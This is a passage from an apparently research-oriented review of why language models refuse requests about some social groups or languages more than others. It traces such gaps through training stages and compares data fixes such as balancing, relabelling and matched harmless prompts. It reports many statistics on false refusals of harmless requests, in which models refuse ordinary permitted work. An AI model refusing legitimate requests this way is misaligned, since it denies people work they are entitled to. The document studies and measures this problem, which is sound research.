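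Very little of the evidence concerns social groups. Khorramrouz and Levy counted refusals by target group with a filter on and off, and Chehbouni and colleagues did so in small models they trained themselves. The other studies below counted refusals without separating groups, compared languages, or measured something other than refusals, so they are useful here mainly for their methods.

### Switching a filter on and off

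Khorramrouz and Levy found that Ethiopians, Turks and Indians were among the nationalities Gemini 1.5 Pro refused most with its adjustable filters off or on, so the model can produce that ranking without them.

The filter may still affect the size of the gaps. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1 and grows as the responses to different groups diverge, was higher with the filter on than with it off. It rose from 0.16 to 0.22 for nationality (chi-square 839 to 1,615), from 0.19 to 0.28 for gender, and from 0.10 to 0.16 for sexual orientation.

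Another of Khorramrouz and Levy's results casts doubt on the filter as the cause of this increase. A filter can only add blocks, so turning it on should not reduce the number of requests that fail for every group. But their counts imply that Gemini refused 446 of the 800 templates for all 21 nationalities with the filter off, and only 303 with it on. A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps some blocked answers did not count as refusals, since the three response types (compliance, partial refusal and refusal) include no category for blocks. Or something else, such as the model version, may have changed between the two runs. The similar rankings are therefore more informative than the change in size.

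A cleaner test would alternate between the two settings, send each prompt several times and record blocks separately from written refusals. Even then, it would cover only the filters that customers can switch off, because any filter that Google keeps on would affect both runs equally. Khorramrouz and Levy also chose the most lenient setting that still blocks anything, so a stricter one might have a larger effect.

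Researchers can learn more by switching a filter on and off at several stages of training. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) compares refusals of harmless and harmful Arabic prompts in a starting model and after SFT, each with and without a guard model. It also tests two versions of DPO. If the guard adds many refusals to the starting model but few after SFT, it is mostly blocking requests that the trained model would refuse anyway. The paper does not break down this comparison by social group, but the same design would work with matched prompts.

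### Comparing checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training. When a developer publishes one for each stage, anyone can run the same matched prompts on all of them and see at which stage a gap appears.

Latif and colleagues tested twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3 on two sets of harmful requests. The table gives the share of unsafe answers at the main stages.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
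|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The stages after SFT hardly matter for Instruct on SORRY-Bench, but its unsafe rate on AILuminate doubles after SFT. A search for the source of a refusal gap could likewise miss the stage responsible if it relied on one set of prompts.

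Training stages with the same name can also have very different effects. Five of the checkpoints came from reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, with different objectives. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3%, for a model trained to follow instructions, to 55.7%, for one trained on general tasks. Anyone attributing a refusal gap to "reinforcement learning" would therefore have to specify the prompts and rewards.

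A gap measured in percentage points can also mislead, because it can grow even when a training stage multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor for both groups. Suppose that after one stage a model refuses 2.0% of requests about group A and 3.9% of those about group B, so the odds of refusal are about twice as high for B. If the next stage multiplies the odds by 30 for both groups, the rates become 38% and 55%, and the gap grows from 2 points to 17. The odds ratio stays at about 2, so researchers who report it alongside the gap can tell a stage that treats the groups differently from one that widens an existing gap by raising refusals for both.

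Comparing checkpoints can also correctly show when a refusal gap appears but lead to the wrong conclusion about its cause. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained model with a billion parameters. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web text, mathematics, or safety text made up of harmful scenarios with critiques. Then they gave all six the same SFT and DPO.

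After SFT, the web and safety copies behaved almost identically, and the safety copy refused no more harmful requests. DPO, which used general preference data and did not target safety, then cut the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. The gap appeared during DPO, but it came from the text the copies were trained on earlier, since that was the only difference between them. Someone who saw only the checkpoints would attribute the gap to DPO.

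Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy, even though both learned the arithmetic equally well. The safety copy also refused more harmless prompts, so the text seems to have preserved refusal in general.

The effect may be much weaker in large commercial models. The extra text was about 1% of the model's earlier training data. When Lu and colleagues added the same amount to a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, the advantage of the safety text shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5. They also didn't compare groups. Text about one group could in principle leave a similar hidden difference that only later training would expose, but this is untested.

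### A language gap that appears during tuning

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to trace a refusal gap between languages to a training stage. They translated harmful English prompts into other languages and compared five languages with plentiful training text, such as English and Spanish, with five that have little, such as Hausa and Urdu. GPT-4 judged whether each answer that addressed the request was harmful or a refusal. This table shows the share of those answers that were refusals, for versions of Llama 2 7B.

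| Version | Languages with much text | Languages with little text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.6% | 19.6% | 3.0 points |
| After Shen and colleagues' SFT | 42.6% | 29.4% | 13.2 points |
| After their RLHF | 34.0% | 22.0% | 12.0 points |
| Meta's chat version | 64.4% | 43.0% | 21.4 points |

The gap was small in the base model and grew with tuning, but Shen and colleagues trace it to pretraining. Their tuning data were translations of the same English examples, so every language had the same amount. They argue that the model couldn't learn much from examples in languages it had barely seen. Consistent with this, their reward model picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in languages with a lot of text, but 49.4% of the time in the others, no better than guessing.

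Their direct test of the explanation is less convincing. They repeated the SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. Refusals rose by 2.4 points in the languages with little text, which they present as evidence that pretraining helps. But refusals also rose by 2.4 points in the other languages, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. ALMA's extra text may have been too limited to close the gap, but this test provides no evidence that better pretraining would close it.

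Translation quality is another possible cause. A machine translated all the tuning data, and it probably made more mistakes in Hausa than in Spanish. If so, the Hausa data were worse despite being equal in amount, and tuning would explain at least part of the gap. To test this, researchers could repeat the training with translations corrected by fluent speakers.

Whatever the cause, the result may not apply to refusals that depend on the target group. Requests about Mexicans and French people are written in the same language, so a lack of basic comprehension can't explain a gap between them. Poor comprehension is a more plausible explanation for gaps between dialects, because the training data contain so little African American Language (AAL).

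### Why base models are hard to compare

A base model continues text and often ignores what the user asked. Neuwinger and colleagues report almost no refusals from base models in their tests. The instruction-tuned versions reliably refused harmful requests and also refused more harmless requests than the base models did. A base model that rarely refuses can't have much of a refusal gap, but it may still contain associations that later training turns into one.

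Shen and colleagues calculated refusal rates using only the prompts a model engaged with. Their base model engaged with only 33.0% of prompts in languages with a lot of text and 24.8% in the others, while Meta's chat version engaged with 90.8% and 36.8%. The comparison between stages is therefore partly a comparison between different sets of prompts, and a model may engage first with the requests that are easiest to understand.

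The choice of denominator can reverse a result. Meta's chat version gave harmful answers to about 32% of all prompts in the languages with a lot of text and about 21% in the others, according to rough estimates made by multiplying the averages. Among only the answers that engaged with the request, the harmful share was higher in the languages with little text, at 57.0% compared with 35.6%. Both comparisons are correct, but only the first includes the many irrelevant answers.

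One way around the problem is to give base models text to complete instead of instructions. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports such a test on models whose pretraining text included regular reflections on safety. Attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base model, but 2.92% and 1.01% against two versions trained on the reflections. This shows that pretraining alone can change how a model handles harmful text. It is unknown whether it would also create refusal gaps, though *Beyond Safe Data* describes odd false refusals by SafeLM, a model with safety-focused pretraining. For example, SafeLM refused to write about a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate.

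Another option is to look at probabilities instead of written answers. For each version of a matched prompt, researchers could calculate

lean toward refusing = log P(refusal) − log P(compliant answer)

where the refusal and the compliant answer are fixed texts, such as "I can't help with that" and "Here is". If a base model gives the refusal a probability of 0.1% for one group and 0.2% for another, and gives the compliant answer 10% in both cases, the leans differ by log 2, or about 0.69. Sampled answers would almost never reveal this difference, but it is the same doubling of odds that grew into a 17-point gap in the earlier example. The result depends on which texts the researchers choose, so they would need to try several.

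*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* similarly uses probabilities to trace values, comparing words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", with words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Llama scored the achievement words higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models gave higher scores to the relationship words. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, before any instruction tuning.

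### Crossing base models with datasets

Researchers can separate the effects of the base model and the dataset by training two base models on each of two datasets, which gives four trained models. This table shows invented values for the refusal gap between two groups in each model.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model 1 | 4 points | 10 points |
| Base model 2 | 6 points | 18 points |

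Starting from the model with the 4-point gap, changing only the dataset adds 6 points and changing only the base model adds 2. If the two effects added up, changing both would produce a gap of 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 points, but the actual gap is 18. The other 6 points are an interaction, which appears only when the second base model is combined with the second dataset.

Switching from dataset 1 to dataset 2 adds 6 points to the gap on the first base but 12 on the second, so how much of the 18-point gap comes from the dataset depends on the convention chosen. Averaging gives 9 points for the dataset and 5 for the base, but this only splits the interaction equally between them. Reporting all four gaps, one for each combination of base and dataset, is more useful. A developer who has to keep the second base can then see that changing the dataset would remove 12 points, and one who has to keep the second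 dataset can see that changing the base would remove 8.

An interaction could arise if the second base already associated a group with danger and the second dataset contained many refusals that reinforced the association. It could also result from measuring refusals in percentages, if the second base and dataset together made the model refuse far more prompts overall. Checking the odds ratios would help distinguish these explanations.

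In Lu and colleagues' experiment, pretraining text and DPO interacted in their effect on refusals. The choice between web text and safety text for pretraining made almost no difference after SFT, but a difference of about 8 points after DPO. This difference required both the pretraining text and DPO, so attributing it to either one alone would be misleading.

Detecting an interaction takes a lot of data. With 800 templates and refusal rates near 50%, each gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points if the responses are independent. The interaction combines four gaps, so its standard error is about 5 points, and a result of 6 points could easily be chance. About 4,400 templates would give an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point interaction. Matching the prompts reduces the number needed, but random variation between training runs increases it.

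In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned both OLMo 7B and T5 11B on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three training runs per combination. They tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a different answer when a question describes the same facts in another way. They then examined whether models resembled each other more when they shared a base model or a dataset.

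The models clustered more strongly by base model than by dataset. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models are close to others in their group and far from the rest. Grouping by base gave 0.104, and grouping by dataset gave 0.028. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

A score of 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlapped a good deal. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design as well as pretraining text, and this experiment can't separate the effects of those differences. Itzhak and colleagues used a form of fine-tuning that changes fewer of a model's parameters, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Heavier fine-tuning might have preserved less of the base model's behaviour.

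Refusals may also follow a different pattern from cognitive biases. Instruction datasets are rarely designed to teach a model to be swayed by wording, but many deliberately include refusals. We should therefore expect the dataset to affect the overall refusal rate more than it affected these biases. An unintended difference in refusals between groups might behave more like a cognitive bias and depend more on the base model.

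In a second example, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on identical preference data with identical settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the difference between achievement and relationship words narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through, and never closed. In experiments that varied the amount of data, using the larger Unified Feedback dataset, the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs to fade.

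That number is not a general threshold. A third base model, Qwen, still differed from both Llama and Gemma after 100,000 pairs. Another team trained Llama and Gemma reward models on more than 630,000 pairs, and a large difference between them remained. Their method deliberately preserves more of the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved the base model's values.

The experiment started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, so the effect of the "base" includes whatever Meta and Google taught them after pretraining. The pretrained models' probabilities suggest, however, that the difference began earlier. These results concern one-word answers about values. They make it plausible that a reward model could inherit a low score for a group's name, as Christian and colleagues found in some reward models. A study of refusals would have to compare the scores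 of refusals and compliant answers for each group.

### Changing the data and retraining

If a particular set of examples causes a gap, a model trained without them should have a smaller gap. Researchers can remove, relabel or replace the examples and train again with everything else unchanged. This tests a cause directly, whereas a crossed experiment can only narrow down the possible causes because two base models differ in so many ways.

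Removing any data can change a model, so the test needs a control in which researchers remove the same number of random examples. Suppose a model's refusal gap is 12 points after normal training, 11 after researchers remove 5,000 random examples, and 5 after they instead remove 5,000 refusals that name one group. The proper estimate of the refusals' effect is then 6 points, the difference between 11 and 5. Chehbouni and colleagues' experiment lacked this control.

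If SFT and the preference data both teach a model to refuse when it sees a certain name, removing the relevant examples from just one of them may leave the refusal gap unchanged, even though both contribute to it. To test for this, researchers would have to remove the examples from each stage separately and then from both.

The order of the training data can matter as well as its content. Lu and colleagues trained two models on the same safety text and web text, but in opposite orders, before identical SFT and DPO. During DPO, refusal on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell by 2.6 points in the model trained on the safety text last and by 12.7 points in the model trained on it first. An experiment that moves examples to a different stage therefore also changes how recently the model was trained on them.

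Developers can run this kind of test on commercial systems. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse unsafe requests and the other to give the most helpful answer that was still safe. Both versions had the same design, pretraining data and other later training. Adding matched prompts about different groups to this comparison would show which kind of safety training produces the smaller refusal gap.

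Before changing preference data, it helps to know which features of an answer they reward. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for identifying these features automatically. The method represents each of two answers as a list of numbers that captures its meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network then breaks the difference down into a few of 32 recurring features, and a language model describes each feature in words. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding answer length constant.

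Preferences about refusals differ sharply between datasets. In LMArena, where members of the public vote on pairs of chatbot answers, refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's HH data, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets, so the proportions could affect how much a model refuses.

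Movva and colleagues then relabelled the harmful examples in which LMArena users had voted against refusals. This raised safety on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 37% without lowering overall performance. The experiment is good evidence that those votes had made the reward model less safe, but it measured the reward model's judgments, not a chatbot's refusals.

The description alone is only correlational, as the researchers point out. People who vote against refusals may dislike refusing itself, or the tone and vagueness that often come with it. The features also miss some of what drives the votes, since they achieved about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing.

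The same regression could look for a refusal gap in the making, with an extra term for the group in the prompt:

log odds of winning = a + b × refusal + c × refusal × group + d × length

Here b is the reward or penalty for refusing in general, and c is how much that changes when the prompt names a particular group. A refusal gap could develop if c is not zero. Movva and colleagues did not include such a term, and few datasets would have enough examples to estimate it. If 0.5% of 100,000 pairs mention a group, and 16% of those compare a refusal with a compliant answer, that leaves only 80 pairs. The win rate of refusals in 80 pairs has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points.

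### Tracing behaviour to single examples

Itzhak and colleagues suggest using instance attribution to find training examples that cause bias. The exact method is to remove one example, retrain the model, measure the change, and repeat this for every other example. This is infeasible with millions of examples, so practical methods estimate the change from the model's gradients, which indicate how a small training step on one example would alter the model's other answers.

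For a refusal gap, the relevant quantity is

effect on the gap = change in refusals for group B − change in refusals for group A

Suppose one training step on a refused request to insult group B raises the chance of refusal by 0.020 points on harmless prompts about group B and by 0.005 points on the same prompts about group A. That example adds 0.015 points to the gap. An example that raises both by 0.020 points makes the model more cautious but doesn't change the gap, so searching for examples that merely increase refusals would find the wrong ones.

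Such a search could find refusal triggers that nobody thought to look for, including descriptions of a group that don't name it. It could also show whether the most influential examples come mainly from SFT or from preference data.

However, the effects of removing single examples don't reliably add up. If 100 examples teach the same association, removing all of them may change the model a great deal even if removing any one changes almost nothing. Researchers should therefore use the estimates to choose a set of examples, retrain without that set, and compare the result with that of removing a random set of the same size. None of the studies described here has traced a refusal gap this way, though Olmo 3's public data would allow it.

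### What outsiders can learn about closed models

People outside a company can usually only send prompts to a closed model and, in some cases, switch off a filter. They can use matched prompts to check whether a gap exists, then replace the group's name with a description. If the gap disappears, the name itself was triggering the refusals, but either a keyword filter or a trigger learned in training would produce that result.

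Comparing an old model with its replacement doesn't solve this problem. OpenAI compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in safety training but also in design, training data and general ability. The patterns were broadly the same as in OpenAI's controlled pair, which makes it more likely that safety training was responsible. An outsider with only the two released models could not have checked them against the controlled pair.

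Open weights help trace a refusal gap to a training stage, but they may not be enough without details of the training data. Shen and colleagues could test Llama 2 before and after Meta's tuning because Meta published both versions. But Meta did not disclose details of its safety data, such as which languages it covered, so the 21.4-point language gap in the chat version could come from uneven data, weak pretraining in some languages, or both. To investigate further, Shen and colleagues had to build their own tuning data, so their experiments show what can cause such a gap in Llama 2 but do not establish what caused it in Meta's version.

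## Changes to training data that have narrowed refusal gaps

Several changes to training data have narrowed gaps between groups in toxicity classifiers and reward models, and others have lowered the average rate of false refusals in language models. None of the results below compares a language model's refusal gap before and after the change, so the evidence that these methods narrow refusal gaps is still indirect.

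When Chehbouni and colleagues removed every prompt with an identity term from the training data, false refusals mostly fell but missed refusals rose. The methods below add, relabel or reweight examples instead of deleting them.

### Adding harmless text about named groups

The oldest method comes from work on toxicity classifiers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of all comments were toxic, so more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

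Dixon and colleagues added harmless text until comments with each affected term were toxic no more often than comments in general. If a share q of all comments is toxic and a term appears in t toxic ones, it must also appear in t(1 − q)/q harmless ones. With q at 10%, a term that appears in 30 toxic comments needs 270 harmless ones. They balanced short and long comments separately because toxic comments tend to be shorter and the classifier was sensitive to length. The 4,620 new passages came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless, and a check of 1,000 passages confirmed this for 99.5% of them.

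To measure the gap, they put about 50 identity terms into the same toxic and harmless sentences, then calculated

false positive difference = sum over all terms of |overall false positive rate − false positive rate for the term|

They calculated the same sum for false negatives. A control classifier got 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead.

| Training data | False positive difference | False negative difference | AUC on ordinary comments |
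|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 |
| With random passages | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 |
| With passages naming groups | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 |

A sum over 50 terms can't exceed 50, so these figures are probably totals across all ten trained versions of each classifier. If so, the false positive rate for a typical term differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the change and 11 after it. The control shows that extra Wikipedia text alone doesn't help. Accuracy fell only slightly, but much of the gap remained.

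The team behind Perspective, Google's moderation service, used the same technique in later versions. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compares the first version with the sixth and finds that bias around identity terms decreased but did not disappear. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues found that LGBTQIA+ terms still raised Perspective's hate scores.

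A developer can also give more weight to some comments already in the data. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, fine-tuned a small language model on 160,000 online comments, first normally and then with weights. Each comment's weight was inversely proportional to the number of comments that mentioned the same group and had the same label, up to a limit. If 200 harmless comments mentioned one group and 2,000 mentioned another, each of the 200 would count ten times as much as each of the 2,000, provided the limit wasn't reached.

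The table shows two measures for four of the groups. Correct ranking is the chance that a harmless comment mentioning the group scores lower than a toxic comment that mentions no group. Extra errors are the group's error rate minus the rate for comments that mention no group, both measured at a cut-off of 0.5.

| Group mentioned | Correct ranking, normal training | Correct ranking, weighted | Extra errors, normal training | Extra errors, weighted |
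|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 78.0% | 88.4% | 19.9 points | 21.7 points |
| Black people | 76.4% | 82.2% | 16.7 points | 22.8 points |
| Muslims | 82.3% | 91.0% | 9.3 points | 6.9 points |
| Gay and lesbian people | 80.1% | 91.7% | 16.5 points | 12.6 points |

Ranking improved for all eight groups that Surana tested, but the gap in errors grew for four of the seven groups with reported figures. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since only 146 test comments mentioned Black people. Weighting also made the classifier worse at ranking toxic comments about groups above harmless comments that mentioned no group, and overall AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.926.

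The weighting also caused a problem that would not show up in the ranking. The normally trained classifier gave none of the harmless comments about white people, Muslims, or gay and lesbian people a toxicity score above 0.99, while the weighted one scored 2.5% to 4.3% of them that high, depending on the group. On a website that automatically removes only the highest-scoring comments, a change meant to protect these groups would have led to the removal of harmless comments about them. Better scores may not lead to fairer decisions, so anyone adapting this method to refusals should judge it by what the model refuses.

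### Varying the group label in preference pairs

In a reward model, the equivalent remedy is to make group labels useless for predicting which answer wins. Kumar and colleagues made three extra copies of each preference pair and put a randomly chosen identity label, or none, in front of each answer. They kept the original winner, so each label was about as likely to appear on the worse answer as on the better one. A reward model can't lower its loss on such data by favouring a label.

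Before retraining, a Llama 2 7B reward model trained on legal advice had an average auto-influence of 0.44 for gender labels and 0.37 for race labels, out of a maximum of 0.5. After retraining, the model had almost no preference between labelled groups. The labels also had much less effect on whether it picked the better answer, and its accuracy on unlabelled answers hardly changed.

The benefit partly carried over to labels missing from the extra data. Training with race labels reduced the effect of gender labels on accuracy, though less than training with gender labels did. This carryover is useful because developers can't list every group in advance.

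However, the retrained models clearly preferred answers with no label. Kumar and colleagues see this as a sign that the models had learned to recognise irrelevant information. The preference could be a problem for refusals, because a reward model that penalises all group names equally would treat the groups alike but could still favour refusals, which often omit the name.

The experiment measured a gap between groups in reward scores, not refusals. A version for refusals would change the group named in the prompt and keep the rater's choice between refusing and answering. That only makes sense if the right choice is the same for every group. It should be the same for a question about a group's holidays, but a medical question can have a different answer for women and men.

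### Harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones

To address false refusals directly, Xue and colleagues took the 248 refusal triggers from their earlier tests, which closely match the harmful training prompts, and paired each with a helpful answer. They compared training on these pairs with training on about 22,000 generic instructions from Alpaca. These are the results for the Llama 3 model that rarely refused anything before safety tuning.

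| Test | Before safety tuning | With 22,000 generic prompts | With 248 matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, general requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless requests refused | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| OR-Bench, difficult harmless requests refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched prompts prevented many false refusals with about a ninetieth of the data, but they also led to more missed refusals, 8.0% compared with 1.4%. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of SFT, missed refusals on the same test rose from 8.2% with generic prompts to 25.3% with matched ones.

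Xue and colleagues also write that their method reduces false refusals to below the level before safety tuning, but their results show this in only two of 20 cases. They tested four combinations of model and training method on five sets of harmless prompts. On the Koala prompts, the Llama 3 model still refused about four times as often as before safety tuning.

The improvement seems to come from the close match between harmful and harmless prompts. When Xue and colleagues trained on looser rewrites, the refusal rate on Koala was 54.6% if the rewrites could leave out one detail of the original and 60.3% if they could leave out several. Both rates are close to the 57.2% for generic prompts.

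These figures are all averages, and none shows whether a gap between groups narrowed. But we can estimate what might happen from the formula for how strongly a group's name comes to signal refusal. In the earlier invented example, which weighted harmful and harmless prompts equally, group A had 90 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones, giving a refusal probability of 90%. Group B had 20 harmful prompts and 180 harmless ones, giving a probability of 10%. Adding one harmless rewrite for every harmful prompt would lower the probability to 90 / (90 + 100), or 47%, for group A and to 20 / (20 + 200), or 9%, for group B.

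The difference would shrink from 80 points to 38. Following the same logic as Dixon and colleagues, a developer would have to add 800 harmless prompts to bring group A down to 10%. Close rewrites and balanced numbers solve different parts of the problem, so a developer may need both.

Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, applied a related idea to the way a request is presented. Models often learn from harmful requests in unusual forms, such as role-play, and may then refuse harmless requests in the same forms. Wu and colleagues put harmful and harmless requests into the same seven kinds of form. One of their methods also adds two terms to the SFT loss:

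loss = SFT loss + λ × (variance of s + γ × penalty)

Here, s measures how strongly the model leans toward refusing just before it responds. The variance term is large when the model leans toward refusing a request in one form but not in another. The penalty applies when a harmful request's average s is too low or a harmless request's average s is too high. Without the penalty, a model could keep the variance term low by refusing everything.

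With this method, Qwen2.5 7B refused 46.7% of harmful requests on altered versions of SORRY-Bench, up from 22.1%. False refusals fell from 25.7% to 17.4% on OR-Bench but rose from 10.7% to 16.3% on XSTest, so whether the method appears to reduce them can depend on the test set. Wu and colleagues tried the method on three models, each with two sources of harmful prompts, and false refusals on OR-Bench fell in only two of the six cases.

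Wu and colleagues did not test social groups, but their variance term would be easy to adapt. If the versions of a request differed in the group they named instead of in their form, the term would directly penalise a refusal gap. Researchers would need to exclude requests where the right response depends on the group.

### Preference training on hateful requests

Besides refusing harmless requests, models give some groups too little protection from harmful requests. Brito and colleagues used DPO to raise Llama 3.2 1B's defence rate for Native Americans from 32% to 73%, although none of the training requests were about them. Each training pair had a refusal from Gemini as the preferred answer and a harmful answer from Llama as the rejected one.

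They also left one method of disguising requests out of the training data, the one against which the model was weakest. The defence rate against that method rose from 6% to 39%. Protection carried over more fully to a new group than to a new disguise, perhaps because the requests about Native Americans used disguises that were in the training data.

The result is encouraging for groups that developers overlook, but it doesn't show that protection became more equal. Brito and colleagues report the increase for the missing group, Native Americans, but don't compare it with the other groups' new rates. Before training, the rate for Native Americans was about 4 points below the model's average of 36%. If the average rose to 85%, their rate would be 12 points below it despite the large improvement.

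The way the pairs were made could also preserve some inequality. Each pair required a harmful answer from Llama and a refusal from Gemini, so there would have been fewer pairs for groups that Gemini protected poorly, unless the researchers balanced the numbers.

The cost is unknown too, because the experiment had no harmless control prompts and did not measure the effect on the model's other abilities.

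Im and colleagues avoided false refusals without fixing the model. They translated hateful English posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them, and translated the results back into English. This cut the false refusal rate on HateXplain from 11.78% to 1.09%.

### Giving the worst-off group more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a large group can outweigh a small one. A worst-group objective instead minimises the loss of whichever group the model serves worst:

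choose the model with the lowest value of max(L₁, L₂, …, L_K)

where L₁ to L_K are the average losses for K groups. Suppose 90% of the preference pairs come from group A and 10% from group B, and a developer can choose between two models.

| | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

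Ordinary training favours model 1, and the worst-group objective favours model 2. Group A pays for the change with a slightly higher loss.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, built this objective into DPO and a similar method called IPO. During training, each group has a weight w, which changes after every step:

new w = old w × e^(η × loss), rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1

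The constant η sets how fast the weights change. If η is 1 and two equally weighted groups have losses of 0.9 and 0.4, the first group's weight rises from 50% to 62%, which gives its examples more influence on the model. The full version also corrects for group size, so that a small group doesn't lose influence just because its examples come up less often.

Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They trained Gemma 2B to prefer the most popular answer in a given country to another answer chosen at random. Compared with ordinary IPO, their method improved results for the country where the model did worst and narrowed the differences in loss between countries. These differences concern opinions, not refusals. They warn that the objective can make average performance worse and offers little advantage when groups are similar in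 size and difficulty.

The model also needed information about which country it was answering for. This is easy to provide when a request is about a group, because the prompt usually names the group. When the group is the users themselves, a developer would have to collect information about them and include it in the model's input. The persona experiments found that including such information can itself change refusals.

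A worst-group objective could backfire if the training data about demographic groups consisted only of hateful requests with refusals as the preferred answer. The model could then reach a low loss for every group by refusing any request that names one. To prevent this, the developer would have to treat harmful and harmless requests about the same demographic group as separate groups in the objective, so that false refusals also produce a high loss.

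Surana divided comments by group and label in this way and tested a worst-group objective on the toxicity classifier. Ranking again improved for all eight groups, but the gap in errors changed little for comments about white people (19.9 to 20.5 points) or Black people (16.7 to 14.7). The classifier's confidence also became a poor guide to its accuracy. Setting aside the comments it is least sure about normally lowers the error rate on the rest, but under this objective doing so raised it. The test was weak because comments that mentioned no group still had 83% of the weight.

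Disagreement among raters is another difficulty. If raters in one group split evenly between a refusal and a helpful answer, the average loss for their choices can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69. The minimum is about 0.33 for a group in which 90% of raters agree. The objective would keep adding weight to the first group even after the model had learned all it could from those raters.

Other results with such objectives offer little evidence about refusals. In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023), methods that gave more weight to the worst-performing group had better general performance than ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. *TPO* (2026), which presents a more recent method for robust preference training, mentions smaller disparities for underrepresented groups only as a possible benefit. Changing how raters'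 votes are combined is another option, but Ali and colleagues measured its effect on toxicity, not on refusals.

### A test before and after the change

A convincing experiment would test the same model before and after the change, using matched harmless and harmful prompts for every group. This table starts with the invented refusal rates used earlier to compare gaps and ratios and adds three possible outcomes.

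| | Harmless, group A | Harmless, group B | Hateful, group A | Hateful, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12% | 4% | 92% | 84% |
| Outcome 1 | 40% | 38% | 99% | 98% |
| Outcome 2 | 2% | 1% | 40% | 37% |
| Outcome 3 | 4% | 4% | 92% | 91% |

Both gaps narrow in every outcome, but only outcome 3 is a repair. In outcome 1, the model refuses more than a third of harmless requests, and in outcome 2 it complies with most of the hateful ones. Researchers who test only hateful prompts, as Brito and colleagues did, cannot distinguish outcome 1 from outcome 3, and those who measure only false refusals cannot distinguish outcome 2 from outcome 3.

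Parts of such a test already exist. Khorramrouz and Levy have 800 hateful templates for 41 groups, and Chehbouni and colleagues have 25 harmless ones for their identity terms. Khorramrouz and Levy's mixed identities could show whether a repair for "Mexican" also works for "Mexican men". Al Hasan and Biswas measure both kinds of error for 13 groups, though with different texts for each group. For user groups, *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tests false refusals with 15 personas that vary gender, race, religion or disability. It uses several paraphrases of each task, which helps separate the effect of a persona from the effect of wording. OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts but sorts them by type of harm, not by group.

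The number of templates matters more than the number of groups. In outcome 3, the gap falls from 8 points to none. With 800 independent harmless templates, that drop would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. With 25 templates, the standard error would be about 9 points, and chance could easily explain the whole drop. Collecting repeated answers to the same 25 templates would help only partly, because the groups might still differ on other wordings.

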